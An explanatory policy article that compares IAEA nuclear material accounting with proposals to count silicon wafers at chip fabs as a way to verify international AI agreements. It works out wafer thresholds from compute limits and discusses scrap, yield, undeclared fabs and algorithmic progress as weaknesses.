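# Counting semiconductor wafers to verify AI agreements, and where the comparison with nuclear material accounting fails

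## How nuclear material and chip wafers are counted

Wafer counting is a proposed way to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors would count the silicon wafers (the thin discs on which factories make computer chips) entering a chip factory and use the count to estimate how many advanced AI chips the factory could have made. The idea comes from nuclear material accounting, the bookkeeping that international inspectors use to check that a country's uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. An AI agreement might cap the number of chips each country makes or require countries to report every chip, and either rule would need some check at the factories.

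Suppose the operator of one such factory, or fab, reports 50,000 wafer starts for the month to an inspector. A wafer start is the entry of one blank wafer into the production line. Even if the number is right, the inspector can't work out from it how many AI accelerators (finished processors for training or running large AI models) the fab made. The fab could have made nothing but phone processors, or as many AI accelerators as its machines allow. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on a count of material, so it helps to see first how that count works and why they can trust it.

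### The nuclear balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, describes the method in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The plant operator keeps the accounts, a national or regional authority sends reports to the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors check the records and reports against their own measurements.

Accounting needs a boundary. A material balance area is a plant, or a part of one, where it is possible to determine how much nuclear material crosses the boundary in each transfer and how much sits inside at any time the rules require. The operator measures the material at fixed points, such as the inputs, the outputs and the stores. Every so often the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means finding and measuring everything inside. Two successive inventories mark the start and end of a material balance period, and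 for that period the operator works out:

MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The first three terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there according to the records, and the last is the amount the operator finds. A positive MUF means that material seems to be missing, and a negative one means that the plant seems to hold more than it should. Outputs include waste as well as product, and the operator has to measure the waste separately. If the operator assumes that whatever did not leave as product left as waste, MUF is always zero and is worthless as a check.

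What a non-zero MUF means depends on the form of the material. In most reactors, the material is in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count and identify one by one. With this method, called item accounting, MUF should be exactly zero, and any other figure indicates a problem, even if only a clerical error. In plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, a non-zero MUF is normal because scales and chemical samples have errors and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when each type of plant closes its material balance, based on operating experience from the 1970s. As a relative standard deviation, it is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store.

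Whether an error of that size matters depends on how much material a bomb requires. The IAEA uses a measure called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. The values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. Unlike critical masses, these values allow for losses in processing. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they go back to estimates that an advisory group gave the agency in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

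A small balance shows how the pieces fit. The figures are invented, for a plant that makes plutonium fuel.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 |
| Plus inputs | 1,000 |
| Minus product shipped | 980 |
| Minus measured waste | 5 |
| Book inventory | 215 |
| Minus closing stock, as measured | 213 |
| MUF | 2 |

The accounts show 2 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). As a simplification, applying the 0.5% uncertainty to the 1,000 kg that passed through the plant gives a standard deviation of 5 kg for MUF. The IAEA typically treats MUF as statistically significant when it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, which is 10 or 15 kg here, so 2 kg is not statistically significant.

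Now suppose someone takes 8 kg, one significant quantity. MUF will then average 8 kg, with the same standard deviation of 5 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at 10 kg goes off about one time in three, and an alarm set at 15 kg about one time in twelve. In a plant with a fifth of the throughput, the standard deviation would be 1 kg and the same theft would be easy to detect. Theft is therefore harder to detect in large plants. In 2005, operators at Sellafield, in England, could not account for 29.6 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities. The British authorities attributed the discrepancy to the accounts and said there was no evidence of a real loss.

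The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for hiding a theft inside the measurement error while keeping the records accurate. A thief can also falsify the records, in which case inspectors have to measure the containers themselves to find the gap. Or the thief can overstate the waste so that the balance closes despite the missing material. Inspectors therefore don't rely on the balance equation alone. They also use seals and cameras to make theft harder to hide, and at some large plants the operator supplies data in near real time so that inspectors can close balances more often than once a year.

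### From blank disc to accelerator

A wafer reaches the fab as a polished disc of crystalline silicon, usually 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. It travels between machines in a sealed box with about two dozen others, and the fab's software tracks it by a code scribed on the disc.

The fab builds the chips in layers, and most layers go through similar steps. One machine deposits a thin film over the whole wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner, which works like an extremely precise projector, then directs light through or off a patterned plate called a mask to print one layer of the design into the resist. It repeats the pattern across the wafer until the surface is full. Developing the resist removes part of it, and an etching machine cuts away the film left uncovered. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts,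 or polish the surface flat for the next layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks and many hundreds of steps, and the wafer typically spends about three months on the production line.

The masks for all the layers of a chip make up its mask set, which prints only that design. If the fab loads another set, largely the same machines will print a different chip on an identical blank wafer, and the number of wafer starts will not change.

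Fabs also differ in process node, the generation of manufacturing process, which sets how densely they can pack transistors. Node names such as "5-nanometre" no longer measure any particular feature of the chip. A 28-nanometre controller for a car and a 5-nanometre AI processor start from much the same blank wafer but are made with different equipment and process steps.

After the last layer is finished, a tester touches fine probes to every die (an individual rectangular chip) and records which ones work. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to use. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size a scanner can print in one exposure, which is a little over 800 square millimetres. It has room for more than 600 dies of 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor. At a yield of 70%, a wafer with 60 dies gives 42 usable ones. A saw then cuts the wafer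 into separate dies, so wafers can only be counted before this step.

An ordinary chip needs only a protective package, but most AI accelerators need advanced packaging, which mounts one or more processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that data can move between them quickly. The memory is also made on wafers, normally in another company's fab, so a national total of wafers may include memory as well as processors. Packaging often happens at a different site from fabrication, sometimes in a different country.

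### A balance for wafers

A material balance for the fab itself is easy to write. The following example is built by analogy with nuclear accounting and does not come from any of the published proposals. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one will have about 150,000 in the line at any time. If it begins a month with exactly 150,000, starts 50,000 more, sends 48,200 finished wafers to testing and packaging, and scraps 900 that broke or were defective, its book inventory at the end of the month is 150,900. If the inspector's count of the line is also 150,900, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero.

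Counts are easier to audit at the fab than at the plutonium plant because wafers are separate items, each with its own code, so there is no measurement error in which a thief could hide a loss. If the inspector's total had come to 150,400, either 500 particular wafers would be missing or the records would contain a mistake, and the inspector could ask for those wafers by number.

Scrap is the weak entry in the account because an operator can write wafers off and then quietly finish them, which corresponds to overstating waste in the nuclear case. If a fab calculates scrap by subtracting output from wafer starts, its account will always balance, so the inspector needs to see the scrapped wafers or their pieces. Fabs also run test wafers that carry no product, and the account has to record these separately.

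The larger problem is that a wafer account counts silicon, while the concern is the circuit pattern on it. The fab adds that pattern after the wafer has passed the first counting point, so an inspector can account for every wafer and still not know what the fab made. Nuclear accounting avoids this problem because it measures the dangerous material itself, which is still plutonium when it leaves the plant, even if its shape or chemistry has changed.

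If a fab resembles any nuclear plant, it is a reactor. Inspectors count the fuel assemblies that go in, and the same number come out, but part of the uranium has turned into plutonium. Counting assemblies doesn't show how much, so the IAEA relies on the reactor's operating records, chiefly how much heat it has produced over the period, and the accounts carry a separate entry for "nuclear production". Inspectors also have to consider that an operator might put undeclared uranium targets into the core and remove them later. A count of items at a fab would likewise need operating data beside it. However, the physics of a reactor ties heat to plutonium fairly tightly, and wafer starts have no similarly close relationship to accelerator output.

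### How the comparison reached AI

Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was among the first to describe a system of accounting for AI chips modeled on nuclear accounting. Yonadav Shavit was working at the same time on monitoring the computing power used to train AI. In Baker's hypothetical agreement, each state tells an international body where its cutting-edge AI chips are and gives the technical specifications and a unique identifier for each. It does the same for the machines that make them. Several layers of inspections then check these declarations. The agreement counts finished chips, but Baker notes that a state could truthfully declare all its chip-making machines and then under-report what they produce, which is the gap that counting wafers would address.

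Baker lists six likenesses between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI ones:

- the equipment has both innocent and forbidden uses;
- plants hold sensitive information even when their owners obey the rules;
- the rules have to bind companies as well as governments;
- the treaties could be between two states or many;
- the system has to withstand a determined state that tries to cheat;
- verified accounts help, of uranium in one case and of specialised chips in the other.

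Most of these similarities hold fairly well for a fab. Chip lines are among the most dual-use industrial equipment, and their owners guard yields and recipes as trade secrets, so inspectors will meet resistance when they seek the information that would make a wafer count more informative. The similarity in accounting is the weakest of the six when the unit is a wafer, for the reason just given. Baker's own unit is the finished chip, which doesn't have this problem.

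Verifying AI agreements differs from verifying nuclear ones in four ways. Negotiators of nuclear treaties had seen what the weapons do, while some AI risks were still speculative when Baker wrote. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but AI has no obvious equivalent, so a wafer inspector has no independent physical trace to check against the records. AI verification may also require inspectors to judge how somebody used a piece of hardware or software, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. The fourth difference helps verifiers, because production of high-end chips is highly concentrated, whereas uranium sources and nuclear plants are relatively spread out. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

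Baker also could not say whether AI would resemble the nuclear case in how much inspection it needs or how much secret information inspectors would have to see. Both questions are still open for wafer counting. Counting wafers alone is attractive partly because it requires so little inspection or access to secret information.

The nuclear record also suggests that the main weakness of wafer accounting would be undeclared fabs, since even excellent records from declared fabs would tell inspectors nothing about them. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The serious failures involved secret plants that the system was not built to find, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Secret plants may be a smaller worry with chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to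 verify and enforce AI agreements, argues that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants have to be too large and complex to hide. It also argues that the small number of fabs and packaging plants makes it feasible to track every chip from fabrication to installation.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) looks for counterparts in AI development and computing hardware to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and assesses the technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility of each counterpart. The IAEA tool closest to wafer counting is the physical inventory listing, an itemised record of all nuclear material at a site. Its counterpart would be a "Hardware Inventory Report", a confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility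 as low for now because it would require an international body with the power to demand it.

In the nuclear system, the listing is only an input to the material balance evaluation, which compares what a state has declared with what inspectors found. Krawec describes that step for nuclear plants but gives no AI equivalent in the main discussion, and the hardware report covers data centres, a much later stage than wafer production. A list of equipment at one moment gives a closing stock, but a balance also requires an opening stock and a record of what came and went in between. The low rating also has more to do with politics than with counting, because the obstacle is the missing authority, and a wafer account would face the same obstacle.

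These two are among many works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. A 2025 literature review covers 43 scholarly works of this kind, on subjects from the early control of new technology to domestic safety rules. It finds that critics often fault such proposals because the two technologies differ, but it defends the comparison as a source of concepts and of warnings about approaches that failed. That is a sensible standard for comparing wafers with nuclear material, since almost the same equation applies to both but means something different for wafers.

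### Two views of a bare count

Several recent proposals would put inspectors in or around fabs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start monitoring at fabrication and let an executive council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. It cites IAEA safeguards as precedent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes fab inspections, which would use methods such as inventory audits to confirm that a plant has the capacity its owner claims and is not making chips without authorisation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors might, for example, enforce a maximum number of chips or a rule that the fab make only authorised designs.

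Those two examples require a wafer count to do quite different things. Little debate on wafer counting has been published, and the two positions below are reconstructions, not quotations.

One position is that a count verifies little unless the inspector also knows which design the wafers carry, which process they went through and who ordered them. A count alone cannot verify compliance with a rule about authorised designs. A strict comparison with nuclear accounting supports this position, because a wafer count without design, process and customer is equivalent to an account that records only kilograms of uranium. Such an account would be nearly useless, since about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% makes one significant quantity, and so do 20 tonnes of depleted uranium. The IAEA does not permit one. Even where a state may combine all its uranium in a single account, it must still report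 the fissile isotopes in grams.

Others accept all of this but hold that the count is still worth having, because it sets an upper bound on the output consistent with what the inspector has verified. If 50,000 wafers went in and each has room for about 60 of the largest dies, then no more than about three million such dies came out, regardless of the mask set or the customer. The operator cannot argue for a higher figure or exceed the bound by hiding a better yield, since the bound already assumes that every die works. An upper bound is the right kind of evidence for a rule that limits the number of chips, but it may still be far too high to be useful, depending on how many accelerators an agreement would count as a violation.

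## Choosing how many wafers would amount to a violation

Nuclear inspectors know how large a loss their accounts must detect because the significant quantity is based on roughly how much material a bomb requires. People dispute whether 8 kg is the right figure for plutonium, but the answer depends on physics and engineering, not on what a treaty allows. No such figure exists for wafers. The parties to an AI agreement would first have to negotiate a limit on computing power, and someone would then have to calculate the wafer threshold, which is the number of wafers needed to make enough accelerators to break that limit. The thresholds below come from applying ordinary chip-industry arithmetic to published figures, not from any of the proposals.

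### From computing power to accelerators

Proposals usually state their limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A limit can apply to the total FLOP used to train a model, or to the speed of a group of chips in FLOP per second. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found numerical limits in four of them. The highest ceiling on speed, from Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, is 10²⁰ FLOP per second. *A Narrow Path* sets its ceiling at 10¹⁹. Each would require a licence starting at a hundredth of its ceiling. The draft treaty on superintelligence would start monitoring at 16 H100 chips.

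The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing power. NVIDIA (2022) announced a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so Aguirre's ceiling corresponds to 100,000 H100s. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would reach the ceiling. An agreement that doesn't specify the number format therefore leaves its limit uncertain by a factor of two.

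Limits on total training FLOP are harder to convert into a number of wafers because that number also depends on how long the chips run. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, about 320 of them would reach that total in 90 days, and about 80 would reach it in a year. A violator willing to train for longer needs fewer wafers, so the agreement would also have to specify a length of time.

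### From accelerators to wafers

Each H100 contains one processor die of 814 square millimetres. To estimate how many dies fit on a wafer, engineers divide the area of the wafer by the area of the die and subtract an allowance for the incomplete dies around the edge:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which would lower the result to 60.

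Not all 63 dies will work. The simplest model of yield is the Poisson model, which assumes that defects land on the wafer independently and at random. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield*, an overview from the professional body for electrical engineers, gives it as

Y = e^(−DA)

where Y is the share of dies with no defect, D is the average number of defects per square centimetre, and A is now in square centimetres. For D, a figure of 0.1 is reasonable. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported 0.10 to 0.11 for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the family to which the H100's process belongs, and TSMC expected to get below 0.10 within months. That figure is old, but there is little sign that newer processes are worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025), the company's 2-nanometre process had fewer defects than the 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre ones at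 the same stage of development.

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average H100 die has 0.814 defects. Since e^(−0.814) is 0.44, 44% of the dies are flawless. That is about 28 per wafer, so 100,000 H100s take about 3,600 wafers.

The Poisson model underestimates yield because real defects cluster, for instance around particles from a machine, and several defects on one die spoil only that die. The usual correction is the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means tighter clusters. With α = 2, 51% of the dies are flawless and the threshold falls to about 3,100 wafers.

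How the manufacturer handles imperfect dies matters more. A full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, but NVIDIA's products use only 132 or 114 of them, so the company can still sell a die with a few bad blocks. Suppose a die is still usable with one defect but not with two or more. Under the Poisson model, 36% of dies have exactly one defect, and adding them to the 44% with none makes 80% usable. That is about 50 dies per wafer, so 100,000 H100s would take only about 2,000 wafers.

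This rule is crude because some defects hit parts that have no spare, and some dies survive several defects. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) describes a better method, which simulates random faults on a design many times and checks how many cores still work and can reach each other. An inspector would need detailed knowledge of the design to use this method.

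The defect density has a similarly large effect. If only flawless dies count, halving it to 0.05 lowers the threshold to about 2,400 wafers, and doubling it to 0.2 raises the threshold to about 8,100. Random variation in yield hardly matters at this scale. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) treats fabrication as a random process and lets a planner choose how certain to be of getting enough working chips. That is sensible for a small order, because the number of flawless H100 dies on a single wafer typically varies by about four around the average of 28. Over 3,600 wafers, the variation shrinks to about 0.2% of the total, so nearly all the inspector's uncertainty is about facts the fab's operator already knows, such as the defect density.

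The same conversion gives a threshold for each of the limits on speed or cluster size:

| Limit | H100s | Wafers if 80% of dies are usable | Wafers if only flawless dies count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 100,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10,000 | 200 | 360 |
| Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 1,000 | 20 | 36 |
| Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 100 | 2 | 4 |
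| Monitoring above 16 H100s | 16 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

The threshold for the two bans is hundreds or thousands of wafers, a loss that inspectors could hope to notice in a large fab. The threshold for the 10¹⁸ licence is about one sealed box of wafers.

Inspectors should use the lower number in each row. If they set the threshold at 3,600 wafers and the violator can use 80% of the dies, 3,500 missing wafers would fall below it but be enough for about 176,000 accelerators. A violator has no customers to satisfy and may accept dies that NVIDIA would throw away. The safest choice is to assume that every die works, which gives a threshold of about 1,600 wafers for 100,000 H100s.

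### Accelerators with several dies

Newer accelerators need more silicon than a scanner can print in one piece. The standard maximum is 33 by 26 mm, or 858 square millimetres, according to *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies. Designers exceed this limit by joining dies in one package. NVIDIA's B200, for example, has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each.

Packaging then adds another loss, because a package that fails its final test takes both dies with it. Epoch AI's conversion divides by this loss as well. With the number of dies per accelerator written out, it is:

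wafers = accelerators × dies per accelerator / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

In its B200 production cost estimate, Epoch AI estimates a die yield of 40% to 70%, most likely 60%, and a packaging yield of 65% to 95%. About 64 B200 dies fit on a wafer. With a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of the range, 100,000 B200s take about 6,500 wafers. The highest yields bring this down to about 4,700 wafers, and the lowest raise it to about 12,000.

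NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, also has two dies of around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). At similar yields, it would need about the same number of wafers per accelerator. Rubin Ultra, which NVIDIA's 2025 roadmap scheduled for 2027, would have four such dies per package and need about twice as many.

In that roadmap, NVIDIA also said it would start counting each die as a GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual name for this kind of chip), where it had previously counted each package, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*. The advertised number of GPUs in a rack doubled, while the silicon stayed much the same. If an agreement limited "GPUs" without defining them, a naming change like this could alter the strength of the limit by a factor of two.

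### An exact count and an uncertain conversion

The errors in a wafer account have different sources from those in a plutonium account. Spent reactor fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of it a year separates about eight tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% at reprocessing plants, which is 80 kg on this plant's yearly balance, or ten significant quantities. If the alarm is set at two standard deviations, the theft of one significant quantity raises the chance of an alarm only from 2.3% to 2.9%, so a yearly balance on its own is close to useless against a theft of that size.

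The example fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. If its count were also off by 1%, 6,000 wafers a year could go missing unnoticed, enough for three violations at a threshold of 2,000. But an inspector with good access can count wafers one by one and should notice if 2,000, or even 20, were missing.

An inspector could be certain that 2,500 wafers were missing from a fab and still not know whether they could make more chips than an agreement allows. Under a limit of 100,000 H100s, the wafers might make 70,000 or 126,000. At a reprocessing plant, everyone agrees on the significance of 8 kg of plutonium, so the inspector only has to determine whether it is missing.

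Choosing a threshold is easier for wafers than for nuclear material. Measurement error forces nuclear inspectors to trade missed thefts against false alarms. Wafer inspectors can assume a high yield of working chips per wafer and lower the threshold without causing more false alarms.

The example fab writes off 900 wafers a month as scrap. If the operator secretly finished all of them, it would make between 25,000 and 45,000 H100s a month, and the total would pass 100,000 within four months even counting only flawless dies. An account that relies on the operator's unverified scrap figures therefore can't support a threshold of 2,000 wafers, however exact the rest of the account is.

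### Why the threshold falls

A wafer threshold goes out of date quickly, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now. This is partly because chips improve. The H100 does about 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as NVIDIA's previous flagship, the A100, from a die of similar size. Reaching a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second therefore took about 320,000 A100s but takes only 100,000 H100s. The mix of chips on sale can also shift within months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, shipments of TPUs, Google's accelerators, rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 while their total computing power doubled.

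Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so an agreement that aims to prevent a capability has to lower its limit over time. It is uncertain how fast the limit must fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), a summary of work at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

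These are costs of running models, so they don't show how many chips a developer needs to train one. They also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, which might explain why the cost falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The 13-fold annual fall is good evidence that a fixed wafer threshold would not stay meaningful for long, but it doesn't show how fast the threshold should fall.

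Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, in FLOP or a similar measure, at which the policy stops being effective. They argue that tracking new chips has no obvious breaking point, because inspectors follow each chip individually. The search for hidden data centres breaks down first. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis and applies to a building that nobody is trying to hide.

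Making 10,000 H100s takes only 200 to 360 wafers. If that many go uncounted, inspectors may have no second chance to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's optimism about production also applies to tracking individual chips, which a wafer count alone does not do. How low a limit the count can support depends on how many wafers inspectors can't explain. If 50 wafers of scrap remain in doubt each month, the count can't rule out the secret production of about 2,500 H100s a month, or 30,000 a year. It would still support a limit of 100,000 if inspectors kept track of the running total, but not one of 10,000.

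Existing chips are a separate difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million of about 20 million frontier AI chips might remain untraced. If these are comparable to H100s, the opening stock of the account is uncertain by about ten times the 100,000 limit.

### Can the parties just revise the threshold?

The parties should be able to account for better chips by revising the wafer threshold. The agreement can state its limit in FLOP per second and have a technical body recalculate the threshold whenever a faster accelerator appears. Manufacturers publish the speeds of their products, and inspectors can test samples. If the parties also restricted research on better chips, the conversion from wafers to FLOP per second would stay the same. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes checking compliance with such a restriction by examining chip designs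 or taking finished chips apart.

Better algorithms are much harder to handle this way, because no data sheet lists how much less computing power a dangerous capability needs this year. The parties would have to agree on an estimate, and those who wanted a looser limit could find one to suit them. The price of a given level of performance is easier to measure, but the earlier estimates of its fall that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. International bodies are also not used to revising such numbers often. The IAEA's significant quantities still rest on estimates from 1977.

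Even with a well-run revision process, the threshold would eventually fall below one wafer, an amount that counting wafers can't detect. Starting from 2,000 wafers, a threshold that falls threefold a year reaches a single box of 25 in about four years and a single wafer in about seven. If it falls 13-fold a year, it reaches a box in less than two years and a single wafer in about three. Both rates come from prices, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

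Lowering the threshold later also does nothing about chips already made. With a threshold of 2,000 wafers, inspectors might reasonably let an unexplained gap of 300 pass. If the parties later cut the threshold to 200, the old gap would become a violation, but the chips may have been running in an unmarked building for years. Wafer codes would let inspectors reopen the case, but they would then have to find a small hidden data centre, which is the task that fails first. It would be safer to investigate every gap from the start, including those far below the current threshold.

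The remaining option is to slow the algorithmic progress that makes a wafer threshold outdated. Scher argues that an agreement to halt AI development needs limits on research as well as chips, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving. Wafer counts can't enforce limits on research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and eight H100s use about a sixth of a wafer. Verification would have to rely on methods such as whistleblowers, interviews and code reviews. Scher informally guesses that banning the research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If that is right, a wafer threshold could stay useful for much longer, but Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether researchers believe they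 would be caught.

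## Deciding what to measure when silicon is abundant and harmless

A threshold in wafers is useful only if wafers are worth counting. Accounting need not fail for silicon just because silicon is abundant and harmless, though these are obvious reasons for doubt. Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight, mostly in sand and rock, while plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, and a few kilograms can destroy a city. But rarity may not be why accounting works for nuclear material.

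### Uranium ore is common too

That conclusion doesn't follow, because uranium itself isn't rare. It is about as common in the crust as tin, and phosphate rock, coal and mineral sands contain traces of it. The IAEA doesn't try to account for all of it. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the IAEA's standard terms for comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34, full accounting starts when the material is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel, and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Before that point, a state has to report only certain exports and imports, and these are exempt if the material is for a non-nuclear use.

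The point where IAEA nuclear material accounting starts has moved over time. Mills turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which conversion plants purify and turn into the gas that enrichment plants use. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the IAEA originally started its accounts at the output of the conversion plants. In 2003 it moved the start back to an earlier purified product, uranyl nitrate. This brought Canada's Blind River refinery under safeguards for the first time, but only once workers fed yellowcake into the production line. Tens of thousands of drums stored there stayed outside the full accounts. By 2015 the IAEA was considering whether to include some yellowcake as well, partly because some suppliers were advertising a product pure enough to make into fuel directly.

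Politics also influenced the choice. Baker lists the starting point among several issues that negotiators settled by compromise between advocates of stricter and looser measures.

Abundance therefore doesn't prevent accounting, as long as the accounts start late enough in the supply chain. INFCIRC/153 also calls for the IAEA to concentrate its checks on stages involving material close to weapons use and to minimize them elsewhere. By the same logic, inspectors would not need to count sand. The polished wafer looks like the natural counterpart of purified uranium, since both are clean feedstocks for later manufacturing.

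Purified uranium has few large uses besides reactor fuel and, potentially, bombs, whereas a polished wafer can become almost any kind of chip. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, an analysis of commercial data on chip factories, counts 1,326 fabs in production worldwide, including research and pilot lines. Only a small fraction of them can make advanced AI processors. An account that started with all polished wafers would mostly record wafers used for car, memory and phone chips.

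### What instruments can tell about uranium

A more serious difference lies in checking material that is already in the accounts. Nuclear inspectors can measure what is in a container without relying on its label, because uranium and plutonium are radioactive and each isotope emits its own pattern of radiation.

One method is gamma spectrometry. As nuclei decay, they emit gamma rays at energies specific to the isotope. A detector records how many rays arrive at each energy, and the inspector compares the result with known standards. Uranium-235 has a strong line at 186 kiloelectronvolts. If the sample is thick enough, the strength of that line is proportional to the enrichment, so uranium enriched to 5% gives about seven times the signal of natural uranium. A fairly simple detector is sometimes enough for this, but plutonium requires one that can separate closely spaced lines.

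Inspectors can estimate how much nuclear material is present by counting neutrons. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons almost at once. A coincidence counter picks out neutrons that arrive together and subtracts the pairs that would occur by chance. The remaining rate depends on the amount of plutonium, and inspectors calibrate the counter with samples of known mass. Uranium splits spontaneously too rarely for this to work well, so inspectors place a small neutron source beside it to trigger fissions and count the resulting neutrons. These measurements have errors, and hydrogen in the sample can distort them, but an operator can't change the readings by altering records.

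Environmental sampling can reveal activities the operator never declared. Inspectors wipe equipment and walls with ultraclean cotton cloths and send them to a laboratory, which can find individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure their isotopes. If the operator declares that a plant enriches uranium only to 5% and a particle turns out to be 60% uranium-235, the operator has to explain where it came from. The particle may date from years earlier. Contamination can mislead the laboratory, so the IAEA can take swipes from the inspectors' own hands and clothes before they enter the plant.

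Wafers have no signature comparable to the radiation from nuclear material. A standard 300 mm wafer contains about 128 grams of silicon, whether it carries phone chips or accelerators. If both designs use the same process, the thin films on top are also made of the same substances. A swipe sample from the factory floor wouldn't show which design the fab had been making. Baker concedes that AI has no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling, and the same is true of gamma and neutron measurement.

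A finished wafer differs from a blank one in how its material is arranged, so an inspector has to read the pattern and know what it means. This is possible with a finished chip, but it takes far more work than holding a detector against a drum of nuclear material, and it requires information that chip designers guard closely.

### What stays the same inside a fab

Written as a formula, the balance for the example fab is:

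wafers unaccounted for = opening stock + wafers started − wafers finished − wafers scrapped − closing stock

The equation works because every wafer that enters a fab is still in the line, has left as a finished wafer, or has become scrap. The number of wafers stays the same until a saw cuts them into dies, except when a process bonds two wafers into one. Makers of image sensors do this, and so do fabs that run power lines along the back of advanced processors. The account then needs an entry for bonding, just as the IAEA has a "rebatching" entry for batches that an operator merges or renames.

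Counting wafers avoids the measurement error of bulk accounting, but a fab meets only half of the IAEA's definition of an item facility. In an item facility, such as most reactors and fuel stores, all the material is kept in item form and each item remains unaltered while it is there. A fab keeps its wafers as separate items, but its purpose is to alter them.

Even in true item facilities, inspectors check what the items are as well as counting them. Spent fuel in a cooling pool gives off a faint blue light, called Cerenkov radiation, and inspectors use special viewers to check that the objects in the pool are spent fuel and not dummies. Someone who removed a finished wafer from a fab could replace it with a cheap one carrying a copied code. The count would still be right, and finished wafers give off no light that inspectors could use to tell them from substitutes.

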